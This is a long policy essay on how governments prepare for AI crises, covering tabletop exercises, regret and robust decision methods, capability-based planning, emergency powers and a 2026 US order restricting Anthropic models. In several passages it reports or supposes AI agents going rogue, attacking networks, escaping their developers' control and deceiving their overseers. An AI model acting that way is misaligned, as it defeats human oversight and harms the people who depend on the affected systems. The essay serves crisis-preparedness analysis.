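Cyber exercises have a more mixed record. After the 1995 sessions, Molander and colleagues recommended putting someone in the president's office in charge of the problem, and President Clinton appointed a national coordinator in 1998. In 1997, the Defense Department ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which government hackers easily broke into its networks. Eighteen months later, the department created a joint task force to defend them. The exercise was not the only reason, because real intrusions in early 1998 had also alarmed officials.

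Molander and colleagues also wanted an immediate assessment of which American systems were vulnerable. Thirty years later, participants in Robot Insurgency still did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, and began with the government's general list of critical sectors. Perhaps nobody had made a better list or the participants had not seen it, but in either case they could not have used one in a crisis.

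More recent exercises on AI have led to written guidance within months. *CISA and JCDC Host AI Cybersecurity Tabletop Exercise* (2025) describes a four-hour session in which more than 50 experts from government and industry practised responding to attacks on AI systems. The US cyber agency, CISA, used that session and a second one in San Francisco to write guidance, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such attacks. The exercises don't show whether companies will follow the guidance during an attack.

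The US Army is also moving quickly after a simulated Pacific war with executives from 14 technology companies. It wants to buy AI tools faster and write a policy on when AI agents may act with less human involvement, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* (2026). The executives know what the tools can do, but some of their companies may hope to sell them, so the Army should get a second opinion from people who aren't selling such tools before it gives AI agents more freedom.

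Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that the results of Pentagon war games often go unrecorded or unshared, so only the participants learn from them. In *Midway to Milliseconds*, it also complains that the department has no common system for turning lessons into policy. ARI wants the Pentagon to hold more war games and use AI in them, so it has reason to stress the failures, but Cygnus shows that even a well-recorded lesson can go unused.

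Practice can still help when the problem is how people work together. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) describes a NATO exercise on an AI-enabled attack in which teams struggled to coordinate across several time zones. An observer said that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". FDD recommends more frequent exercises under the same conditions. These should help officials learn whom to call, but they won't give officials legal powers they lack.

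A government can best check whether it has learned a lesson by running the exercise again after acting on it. Smith and colleagues plan something similar. In future sessions, they may give participants a way to identify the attacker quickly, or assume that the government has already protected its infrastructure, to see whether either changes the response. A European government could do the same with FlowGPT once it has agreed a threshold for a national crisis. The threshold needs rewriting if a new group of officials still spends the first turn arguing about whether they are in a national crisis.

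## How do scenarios become a list of what a government must be able to do?

After a few scenario workshops and exercises, officials have a long list of things they wish they could do, from disconnecting a data centre to reaching their Chinese counterparts at short notice. They cannot pay for everything on it, and experts cannot predict which crisis will come. Under this deep uncertainty, planners can look for options that would work acceptably in many futures, rather than the best option for the most likely one.

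### Choosing by regret

Suppose a health ministry wants to limit the damage from AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and can afford one of two options. Under option A, AI companies agree to look for attackers among their users and block them. Under option B, hospitals get backup systems that let them work without their main computers. The ministry estimates the total loss in three futures, in millions of pounds, including the cost of the option:

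| Future | Loss with A | Loss with B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a company's closed model | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Criminals use an open-weight model | 90 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Rogue agents attack by themselves | 80 | 50 | 30 | 0 |

An option's regret in a future is its loss there minus the smallest loss that any available option would have had:

regret of option = loss with option − loss with the best option for that future

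The largest regret is 50 for A and 20 for B, so a ministry that wants to minimise its largest regret chooses B. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) took this measure from the statistician L. J. Savage. They call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and across the different values people use to judge the results.

A is better if the ministry has good reason to expect the first future. With a probability of 0.9 for that future and 0.05 for each of the others, the expected loss is 17.5 for A and 31.5 for B. If the second and third futures are equally likely, the two options break even when the first has probability *p*, where

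10p + 85(1 − p) = 30p + 45(1 − p)

which gives *p* = 2/3. Officials who disagree about the exact probability can still agree on B if they all put it below two thirds. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of check whenever an analysis relies on probabilities: how far would they have to change before the conclusion changed?

A more cautious ministry might look only at each option's worst loss. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes this approach as often too conservative. For example, an option C that lost 49 in every future would have the smallest worst loss, because B can lose 50. But C would lose 19 more than B in the first future and 9 more in the second, and only 1 less in the third. B would still have the smaller maximum regret, at 20 compared with 39 for C.

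Choosing by largest regret has its own faults, some of which Savage himself pointed out. The calculation ignores probability, so B would win even if the second and third futures each had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. People can also manipulate the result by misstating how much weight they give to each future. Lempert and colleagues therefore use the formula only to find promising strategies, then show decision-makers the futures in which those strategies would do badly.

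### Robust decision making

Lempert and Popper trace this method, robust decision making, to work at RAND in the early 1990s. The problems they were studying included climate change and the move from communism to market economies in eastern Europe. Their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how imperfect computer models could help people make decisions, particularly about future wars.

Analysts first ask decision-makers what they want to achieve, what they could do and what they cannot control. The analysts then build a computer model of how actions and events lead to outcomes. The computer runs each strategy through hundreds to millions of futures and searches for those in which the strategy fails. People study the failures, improve the strategy and test it again. Lempert and colleagues prefer to include a few futures that may be impossible, since leaving out one that matters would do more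 harm.

They tried the method on global economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. None of the fixed policies they tested was robust. They did better with a policy called Safety Valve, which sets an environmental target but lets later decision-makers relax it if meeting it proves too expensive.

Climate researchers still use this approach. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across several models of the climate and economy without assigning each model a probability. As the title indicates, the policies that hold up best cut emissions faster.

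Analysts of AI crises have no comparable set of models. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks cover one class of threat, and nobody can simulate how a government would cope with rogue agents in a thousand futures. Anyone who applies robust decision making to AI crises therefore has to replace most of the computer runs with expert judgement.

### Capability-based planning

Defence planners had a similar problem when they could no longer be sure whom they would fight. An army that plans for one tank battle on one border will buy tanks and build fuel depots nearby. An army that uses capability-based planning works out what it must be able to do in many possible wars, such as move a brigade a thousand kilometres in a week.

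The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. It says the main fault of earlier American defence planning was its reliance on single scenarios, more than its attention to particular threats. In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, a RAND study for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Davis (2002) explained how the Defense Department could adapt its analysis to this approach. Bennett, Davis and colleagues (2003) report that the department had adopted the approach by January 2003.

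Capability-based planning works well with robust decision making. It supplies the list of things to consider, which robust decision making then tests against many futures. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) used robust decision making to test which mix of munitions the military should buy.

The US Department of Homeland Security applied the approach to domestic emergencies in its 2007 Target Capabilities List, which it derived from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of them involved terrorism, so the list was weighted towards what a government needs after an attack. The scenarios also stayed the same long after the threats had changed. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment works in a similar way, but its scenarios come from a risk register that includes no AI emergency among its acute risks.

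### The Arcadia pilot

In August 2026, five researchers in a programme run by Arcadia Impact tried to fill that gap. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) covers four types of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attack and AI-enabled cyberattack.

For each class, the researchers chose three axes with two possible values each, which gave eight combinations. The axes for cyberattack were whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI system, and whether the system acted alone or needed a person's approval. For loss of control, one axis was whether AI had begun to improve itself. The researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and took the most severe if several fitted. They selected for variety rather than likelihood, and declared the axes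 in advance so that readers could see what had shaped the collection.

None of the axes covers which country the AI system is in. Two attacks could therefore be classified the same way even if the government could send police to the data centre in one case but would have to ask a foreign government for help in the other.

The researchers then listed 65 state capabilities. Each combines an action with something to act on, such as "contain" with "computing power" or "deployment". They used five tests to rate a capability in a scenario:

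| Test | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for it? | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | 1 (negligible) to 3 (major) |
| Externalities | How much harm would using it do to others? | 1 (low) to 3 (severe) |

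Hindsight could easily distort these ratings. If rogue agents attack on Monday, disconnecting their data centre that day would work best, but investigators may not trace them until Wednesday. Mengesha and colleagues therefore divided each scenario into moments. They rated each capability from the earliest moment when the need existed, a well-meaning government would know it should act, and the action could reach its target. Here, they would rate the disconnection from Wednesday.

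### The "no-regret" rule

A government needs a decision rule to turn the ratings into a ranking of capabilities. Under the researchers' "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario in which it is applicable, has an effectiveness of at least 2 (it helps at least partly) and has externalities of no more than 2 (it does no severe harm to others).

Here is an invented example with three capabilities and four scenarios. The first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is externalities:

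| State capability | Hospital attack, closed model | Hospital attack, open-weight model | Rogue agents in data centres | Biological attack planned with a closed model | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring agencies together under one lead | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 |
| Order a company to suspend its model | 3, 2 | Not applicable | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Disconnect data centres | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 2 | Not applicable | 1 |

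Disconnecting data centres would help the hospitals in the first scenario, but it fails the test because it would also cut off thousands of businesses that were in little danger. It passes in the third scenario because the rogue agents threaten those businesses too.

A stricter rule counts only scenarios where a capability scores 3 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for externalities. Under this rule, bringing agencies together drops from four points to zero, and the other two capabilities get one point each. A government may need both coordination and the power to intervene, because a crisis team is of limited use if it can't stop the attack, and a shutdown power is of limited use if nobody knows who should use it.

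The rule's name is misleading because the rule does not measure regret in Savage's sense. It does not compare a capability with better uses of the same money. It also does not account for price, since a capability that costs only money and effort gets the lowest score for externalities, whether it costs £1 million or £5 billion.

### What the pilot suggests

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. If that result holds, a government could start on coordination before ministers agree on how much risk they will accept. The researchers suggest two inexpensive steps: naming a lead institution for each class of crisis, and checking whether officials already have working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

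The stricter rule was again the exception. Mobilising institutions passed it in only 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system's deployment rose to 32%, the highest share of any capability. Containing computing power, models, deployment and infrastructure was needed only in the worst scenarios. A minister who wanted to prepare for an existential catastrophe could begin with these four capabilities.

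Coordination may also rank highly because the category is broad. Almost any emergency requires agencies to work together, and doing so rarely harms outsiders. If the researchers had split it into separate capabilities for the health, finance and interior ministries, each would probably have applied to fewer scenarios and ranked lower.

The researchers judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. Unprepared demand, meaning cases in which a scenario called for a capability that a government could not improvise, was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because most countries already have health and cyber agencies, but few have an office that deals with rogue AI. The researchers do not make clear whether the percentages are of all combinations of capability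 and scenario or only of those in which the scenario called for the capability, so the figures are better for comparing these risks than for estimating the size of the gap in preparedness.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters considered as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities necessary. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working when needed, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. Funding half the list might therefore achieve very little. This conclusion depends heavily on the raters' judgement that nothing could replace a missing capability, and people in real emergencies often find substitutes that planners did not foresee.

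The researchers made the ratings themselves, without the large expert panel they had wanted, and say they are not strongly confident in the results. A full set would cover about 1,800 combinations of capability and scenario, each rated on up to five tests, preferably by several people. The researchers also tried using language models as raters, but say the models would need to be checked against experts before anyone relied on them.

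The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, although a scenario for every combination would make 32. The ranking appears to be based on 28, since the shares of 0.04 and 0.32 match 1 and 9 scenarios out of 28. One scenario more or less would hardly change the order, but a government that wanted to rely on the work would need to know which scenarios were included.

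### Plans with signposts

In the hospital example, the ministry chose between A and B at the start, but it could instead start with A and switch to B if a signpost appeared, such as an open-weight model taking over one of AISI's simulated networks. Suppose switching late adds £5 million to the loss with B. If the warning comes in time in both bad futures, the ministry loses £10 million, £45 million and £55 million in the three futures. Its largest regret is £5 million, compared with £20 million for choosing B immediately.

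But rogue agents might attack before any signpost appears. In that case, the ministry would still have only A in the third future and would lose 80. The largest regret of waiting would be 30, so buying B immediately would be better.

A signpost therefore has to appear early enough for the government to finish the work it triggers. If hospitals need a year to install backups, the ministry would need a much earlier signpost, perhaps a closed model completing half the steps in such a network.

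Assumption-Based Planning, another RAND method, uses signposts along with shaping and hedging actions. Planners identify the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they proved false. They then take shaping actions to keep those assumptions true, and hedging actions to limit the damage if they prove false. For example, a plan based on A assumes that attackers will use closed models. As a shaping action, the ministry could persuade developers to delay publishing models with strong hacking abilities, and as a hedge it could buy backups for the largest hospitals.

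Governments often need to prepare their response before the signpost appears. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a government can wait for evidence of unemployment before it pays out more support, but it may need years to pass the laws and build the systems for those payments. If it starts preparing only when the job losses appear, workers will go without help when they need it most.

Sarma and colleagues recommend signposts but are wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone dramatically changed policy. People disputed what each result meant, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody could have specified in advance. This is a good reason not to base a whole response on one test score, but a trigger that only starts a review can be easy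 to ignore.

### If-then commitments for states

AI companies have made stronger promises called if-then commitments. A company commits to taking stated measures, such as tighter security, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. The company must decide beforehand what it will do, but it doesn't have to predict when a model will reach that level.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the idea was first proposed with states in mind. A government could commit, for example, that if AISI finds an open-weight model that can take over a defended hospital network, the health ministry will start installing backups within 30 days. The commitment would also have to name the official in charge, the legal power and the budget, because without them it would only state an intention.

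Such commitments would reduce a government's dependence on companies' promises. Developers use different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. A company also risks losing customers if it slows down alone. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Anthropic now makes any slowdown depend partly on what its rivals verifiably do. A government could check the companies' test results and enforce the same duties on all of them, but only if it has enough qualified staff.

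Reporting laws have a similar weakness. A company may promptly tell a regulator that its model has escaped, but the report will not help much if the regulator cannot trace the model or order anyone to stop it.

An automatic commitment is most useful when delay could do serious harm and a false alarm would do little. If an alarming test result turns out to be wrong, convening a crisis team wastes only an afternoon, so officials can do it automatically. Disconnecting a country's data centres could do severe harm, so a minister should hear the evidence first. The Arcadia researchers do not propose triggers for automatic action or for a minister's decision. Their method helps a government decide what it should be able to do, but not when to start funding those capabilities.

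### Cost-benefit and multi-criteria appraisal

Finance ministries already use cost-benefit analysis to compare options. Officials put a monetary value on each effect, multiply it by the effect's probability and choose the option with the largest net benefit. Unlike the no-regret rule, this method accounts for what each option costs, and it lets ministers compare hospital backups with flood defences. But officials need probabilities, and they must put a monetary value on effects that people may refuse to price, such as a loss of democratic control.

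Analysts often handle uncertain inputs by varying them to see whether the answer changes. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* calls this sensitivity analysis the most common way of dealing with deep uncertainty. The break-even probability of two thirds in the hospital example comes from the same approach. A ministry that already uses cost-benefit analysis could add a break-even probability without adopting a new method, and would often get most of the advantage of robust decision making.

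In multi-criteria analysis, officials score each option on several criteria without converting them all into money. Many versions then combine the scores using weights, which can hide serious faults. Suppose a ministry scores measures from 1 (ineffective) to 3 (highly effective) and from 1 (severe harm) to 3 (low harm), then averages the two scores. An ineffective measure that does little harm, a highly effective measure that does severe harm, and a measure that is moderately good on both would all get 2.

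The no-regret rule would reject the first two measures and keep the third, because it sets a minimum standard on each criterion. Mengesha and colleagues chose minimum standards so that a high score on one criterion could not make up for a low score on another. The rule is also easy to change without rating the measures again. The drawback is that a measure with severe side effects fails even if it would save a million lives. A government could use the rule to make a shortlist, then look again at any rejected measure that scored 3 for effectiveness.

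### Equal weights are still weights

Mengesha and colleagues weight every scenario equally to avoid saying which are more likely. They concede that this is "a stance and not neutrality". Seven of their scenarios are existential, so if there are 28 in total, those seven make up a quarter of the weight in the ranking. An official could reasonably object that this is far too much or far too little.

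The choice of scenarios can easily change the result, as the invented example shows. Ordering a company to suspend its model has two points, and disconnecting data centres has one. If the researchers add two more versions of the rogue-agent scenario with the same ratings, disconnecting data centres rises to three points and moves ahead of suspending a model, which stays at two, although nobody has changed a rating or learned anything about the danger. The twelve terrorism scenarios on the American list had the same effect on a larger scale.

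Analysts can at least show how much the weights matter. With the original four scenarios, disconnecting data centres overtakes suspending a model if the rogue-agent scenario gets more than 40% of the weight and the other three share the rest equally. Ministers can then discuss whether rogue agents are probable or severe enough to deserve that much weight, without having to settle on an exact figure.

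The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise a deeper version of the problem. *Tough enough?* examines robust satisficing, the advice to choose a strategy that does well enough across many futures. One of their challenges is that this advice may implicitly rely on probabilities. A strategy that does well in 90 futures out of 100 sounds reassuring, but perhaps only because people assume that the real future will probably be among the 90. If the other ten were much more likely, the strategy would be a poor choice.

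The other challenge to the "well enough" standard is that a better option may be available. If the health ministry will accept any loss up to £50 million, option B passes in all three futures. An option that lost £5 million less in every future would also pass, and the standard would rank the two equally. Comparing regret avoids this particular mistake because the better option would have the smaller regret.

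### Preparing for everything

For almost any precaution, a planner can imagine a future in which it would be useful, so the goal of robustness can be used to justify buying all of them. People often claim that preparing too little for advanced AI is worse than preparing too much, and Sarma and colleagues warn that this claim, taken to extremes, can justify almost any spending on precautions. That spending leaves less money for existing patients.

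One suggestion is to start with investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical staff who can evaluate AI systems. Strict safety rules that make sense only if it arrives soon need more justification and a date for review. This helps a minister decide what to fund first, but not how many evaluators to hire.

Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret can limit spending if planners include a future in which nothing goes wrong. An option's regret is how much more it loses than the best option in the same future. Suppose full protection costs £100 million and prevents all damage, while basic protection costs £10 million and leaves £150 million of damage in a crisis. In a crisis, basic protection loses £160 million in total, £60 million more than full protection. In a quiet future, full protection costs £90 million more than basic protection.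 Planners who consider only crises would therefore choose full protection, while those who consider both futures would choose basic protection because its largest regret is smaller.

Basic protection has the lower expected loss unless the probability of a crisis is above 60%. The Arcadia collection contains only crises, and its ratings don't include what each capability would cost. A finance ministry should add those costs and a scenario without a crisis before it uses the ranking to set a budget.

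## Which powers and plans have analysts proposed, and which have governments adopted?

A health ministry needs only money to buy backup systems for hospitals, but an official needs legal authority to order a company to suspend an AI model. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that British officials lack this authority. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of the centre's report, quotes its view that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to TIME, the centre made 34 proposals, which it hoped ministers would include in a long-delayed AI bill.

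Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the same problem in an earlier American paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They wrote scenarios for three emergencies and asked what the federal government could notice and do in each. The emergencies were an AI system escaping its developer's control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and users getting round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In 2025, RAND published two reports on planning for loss of control.

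### Noticing the emergency

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to automate its own research. Tests suggest the model will soon be able to deceive the people overseeing it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues therefore proposed a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with companies' employees, and auditors who work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants.

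*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that detection still depended on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with few independent checks. It recommended that governments consider making incident reports compulsory and that they protect employees who disclose dangers.

A resident auditor might have noticed what OpenAI's agents were doing before they attacked Hugging Face. But the company's own security staff misjudged the early signs, and an auditor could have misjudged them too. Auditors also see trade secrets, and after a few years in the same office they may come to share the company's idea of what is normal.

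California, New York and the European Union already require companies to report AI incidents, but The Future Society, a non-profit that works with officials on AI emergencies, warns that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

In China, the national standards committee TC260 recommends that companies automatically monitor what users enter and what models produce, in real time. This monitoring could expose someone planning an attack, but also a critic of the government. Zhang and colleagues note that a 2023 regulation already requires companies to show that their models uphold "core socialist values". A democracy that copied the monitoring would need strict limits on who may see the results and why.

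### Deciding who is in charge

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks do not agree on one. According to Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Boudreaux and colleagues argued in the second RAND report that governments should urgently start planning their response, and outlined the institutions they would need first.

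In Britain, the department that handles a subject from day to day also leads the response to an emergency in it. This works well for a flood, but if hospital computers fail across England, the cause might be a faulty update, a criminal gang or a rogue AI agent, and each could put a different department in charge. Officials may not know the cause for several days. A committee of the UK Parliament found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments are responsible for which aspects of national security.

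The Cabinet Office partly addressed this in 2025 by merging the staff who plan for emergencies with those who manage them, in a new COBR Directorate. It has also strengthened its own role in leading "whole-system" emergencies. An AI-enabled attack on hospitals, banks and water companies would probably go straight to the directorate. Delay is more likely on the first day, when the attack still looks like a computer fault in one department.

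Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency unit in the US government that would forecast dangerous model capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also recommended regular drills and a written plan for each type of emergency, with triggers for activating it. They noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risk. Without authority over other departments, the unit could not make them act on its warnings.

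The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a smaller step, telling agencies to add AI to their existing playbooks for cyber incidents and to have their security chiefs consult their AI officers. Better playbooks would help with an attack on a federal network, but much less if someone had used a model to make a biological virus, because there might be no damaged computer to investigate. The Future Society says that no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

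China's written plans go further. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 TC260 issued guidelines that divide incidents involving generative AI into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what companies should do in each of the four phases set out in the country's Emergency Response Law. Chinese companies and officials can therefore at least describe an incident on the same scale, which the European officials in the FlowGPT exercises could not do.

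Zhang and colleagues think these rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security failures. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer maintain a safety policy based on if-then commitments. For example, a developer might have to tighten security and warn the regulator once a model could guide a novice through making a virus. The warning would come before anyone had misused the model, but the regulator would need its own experts to tell whether the developer had set its thresholds too high.

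### Getting information from companies

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants British ministers to be able to demand information from AI developers in an emergency. If attackers used an AI model against hospitals, officials would want to know which accounts the attackers had used, whether the developer had blocked them and whether anyone had copied the model. Ministers now rely largely on voluntary commitments, which the centre calls "imperfect and fragile". After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI decided how much of its agents' activity METR could examine.

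A power to demand information can also cause problems. A description of how attackers bypassed a model's safeguards would help other attackers if it leaked. Answering officials' questions also leaves engineers less time to stop the attack. A short list of standard questions, agreed with companies in advance, would reduce both problems.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from developers and evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

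The threat of a fine is enough to make most companies answer the Commission eventually. But the EU designed the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act, and a fine imposed months later doesn't help a hospital that needs an answer by the evening. The Commission could set a very short deadline, but it would also need staff on duty who could understand the reply.

### Restricting a model

The most far-reaching British proposal would let ministers direct AI companies in a crisis and restrict access to their models. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the centre's report, told TIME that officials might otherwise pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". He thought it unwise to rely on laws written 20 or 50 years ago without AI in mind.

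One such law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which is broader than his criticism suggests. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including disruption to health services or supplies of money, the government can make temporary regulations. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, so the government could probably use them to order a company in Britain to suspend a model. But the need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and the regulations must be proportionate. They expire within 30 days, or seven days after ministers put them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then.

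The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an AI emergency, its lawyers would have to write the first regulations of this kind during the attack. Ministers do have a power to intervene, so the claim that they have none goes too far, but the centre is right that they have not prepared or practised using it. The centre's case is strongest when a danger is serious but not yet urgent, because the old Act might not apply. An example would be evidence that a widely used model could disable hospital networks, before anyone has tried to use it that way.

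### The American order of June 2026

The United States has since imposed such a restriction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter about two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the letter required the company to get permission before giving access to foreign nationals anywhere, including in the United States. Officials worried that people could get round the models' safeguards.

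Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied with the order. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. The department eased some of the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, ended the order on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

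A government can therefore restrict a model within a day, without an AI-specific law, if the developer is within its reach and obeys. Commerce wanted its order to exclude foreigners, but American companies also lost access. Neither security teams nor attackers could use the two models.

It was also hard for outsiders to judge whether the order was lawful or justified. Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label it a supply-chain risk after they failed to agree a contract. These accounts do not show that the dispute led to the order, but the suspicion was hard to dismiss because the order was secret. Under the British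 Act, ministers would have had to seek Parliament's approval well before the 18 days were over.

The danger of misuse is greater when a leader wants to stay in power. He could call an election protest an emergency, cut off his opponents' access to AI and keep his own. A law on emergency restrictions could make this harder by requiring ministers to publish their reasons within days, letting a court review the order quickly and ending it automatically unless the legislature renewed it. None of these safeguards would delay the first order.

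An honest government can also suspend a model by mistake. As with hospital backups, ministers can compare the cost with the damage they might prevent. If a suspension costs £50 million and the danger, if real, would do £1 billion of damage, they should suspend the model if the danger is more than 5% likely to be real. If hospitals and banks depend on the model, suspending it might cost £500 million, and the threshold would rise to 50%. A country that relies more heavily on a model therefore needs stronger evidence before suspending it, and may have to wait longer to act.

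Gruetzemacher suggests different authorisation rules for different incidents. When AI systems fail by accident, for example because many agents interact too quickly for people to follow, he favours automatic interruptions that officials can soon reverse, like a halt in stock market trading. If a system is working against its operators, he wants senior officials to authorise planned steps of increasing severity as they learn more. This would keep the most consequential decisions with people accountable for them, but officials would have to tell an accident from an attack on the first day, which participants in RAND's exercises could not do.

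A British emergency power would be weaker than the American one because most leading developers are American. Ministers could order a developer to block users in Britain, and they could give orders to data centres there. But if criminals in another country were using a model in Virginia to attack British hospitals, blocking British users would not stop them. The EU has the same problem. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the European market.

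### Recovering

Officials also need a way to decide when an emergency is over. Gruetzemacher warns that if they lift restrictions before they have dealt with the cause, the emergency will resume. Banks and shops will press for an early end to the restrictions, so it would help to agree beforehand what evidence investigators need and who decides whether they have it.

The public will need information throughout an AI crisis. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute want a British strategy for AI in crises, because people use AI tools after terrorist attacks to spread false claims and incite violence. Chatham House (2026) advises governments to prepare explanations of an AI crisis that would win public support without causing panic. That is risky if the cause is uncertain, since a government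 that blames the wrong attacker may lose trust it needs later. It would be safer to prepare practical advice, such as where to get water or cash, and to say what investigators do not yet know.

Analysts have proposed fewer AI-specific measures for this stage, probably because much of the work is the same whatever the cause. The Cabinet Office says it has trained more than 4,500 civil servants in crisis management since 2023 and has held the largest pandemic exercise in British history. It is also reviving its "War Books", which set out what each department should do as a war approaches. The same people could use these plans to restore hospitals and food supplies after an AI-enabled attack.

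### Stop the model or withstand the damage?

Analysts disagree about where governments should focus their efforts. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law from the campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence in Britain and create powers to monitor and control work on it. The argument for such a ban is that if people cannot control a system far more capable than they are, they have to stop it before anyone builds it, because measures such as hospital backups would make little difference afterwards.

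Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, starts from more ordinary accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Companies are now adding unpredictable AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become common. He wants countries to judge their AI strategies by net benefit, meaning the gains left after subtracting the damage.

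On this view, a country that adopts AI later can still gain more overall. Suppose country A gains £100 billion a year from AI and loses £40 billion of it to accidents, so its net gain is £60 billion a year. Country B starts two years later but is better prepared and loses only £20 billion a year, so its net gain is £80 billion a year. In billions of pounds, *t* years after A starts, A has gained 60*t* and B has gained 80(*t* − 2), so B catches up eight years after A starts.

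The argument depends on how A's losses and its lead change over time. B never catches up if A learns from its accidents and cuts its losses to £20 billion after two years, and B may fall further behind if A's early lead lets it build better AI each year. Jackson claims only that resilience, the ability to withstand damage and recover from it, could decide the competition in some plausible futures, and the arithmetic supports that.

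His argument supports preparing for frequent, moderate accidents more than for a catastrophe. He describes possible incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more, and says that even the largest would fall well below a national catastrophe. Some of his "normal" accidents would still count as catastrophes under Zhang and colleagues' lower threshold. But neither his accidents nor theirs resemble the event that ControlAI fears, which would leave nobody able to recover.

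The Centre for Long-Term Resilience takes a position between the two. It wants a power to restrict models, but Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". One advantage of this approach is diplomatic, though that doesn't show preparedness is enough. TIME notes that the Trump administration tends to see rules on the models themselves as hostile to American business, and Britain wants to stay on good terms with it.

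Gruetzemacher also favours resilience because governments can begin at once, without first settling whether to pause AI development. He adds that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope with one. The calculation for suspending a model supports this point. If manual backups in hospitals and banks cut the cost of a suspension from £500 million to £100 million, ministers could act at a probability of 10% instead of 50%.

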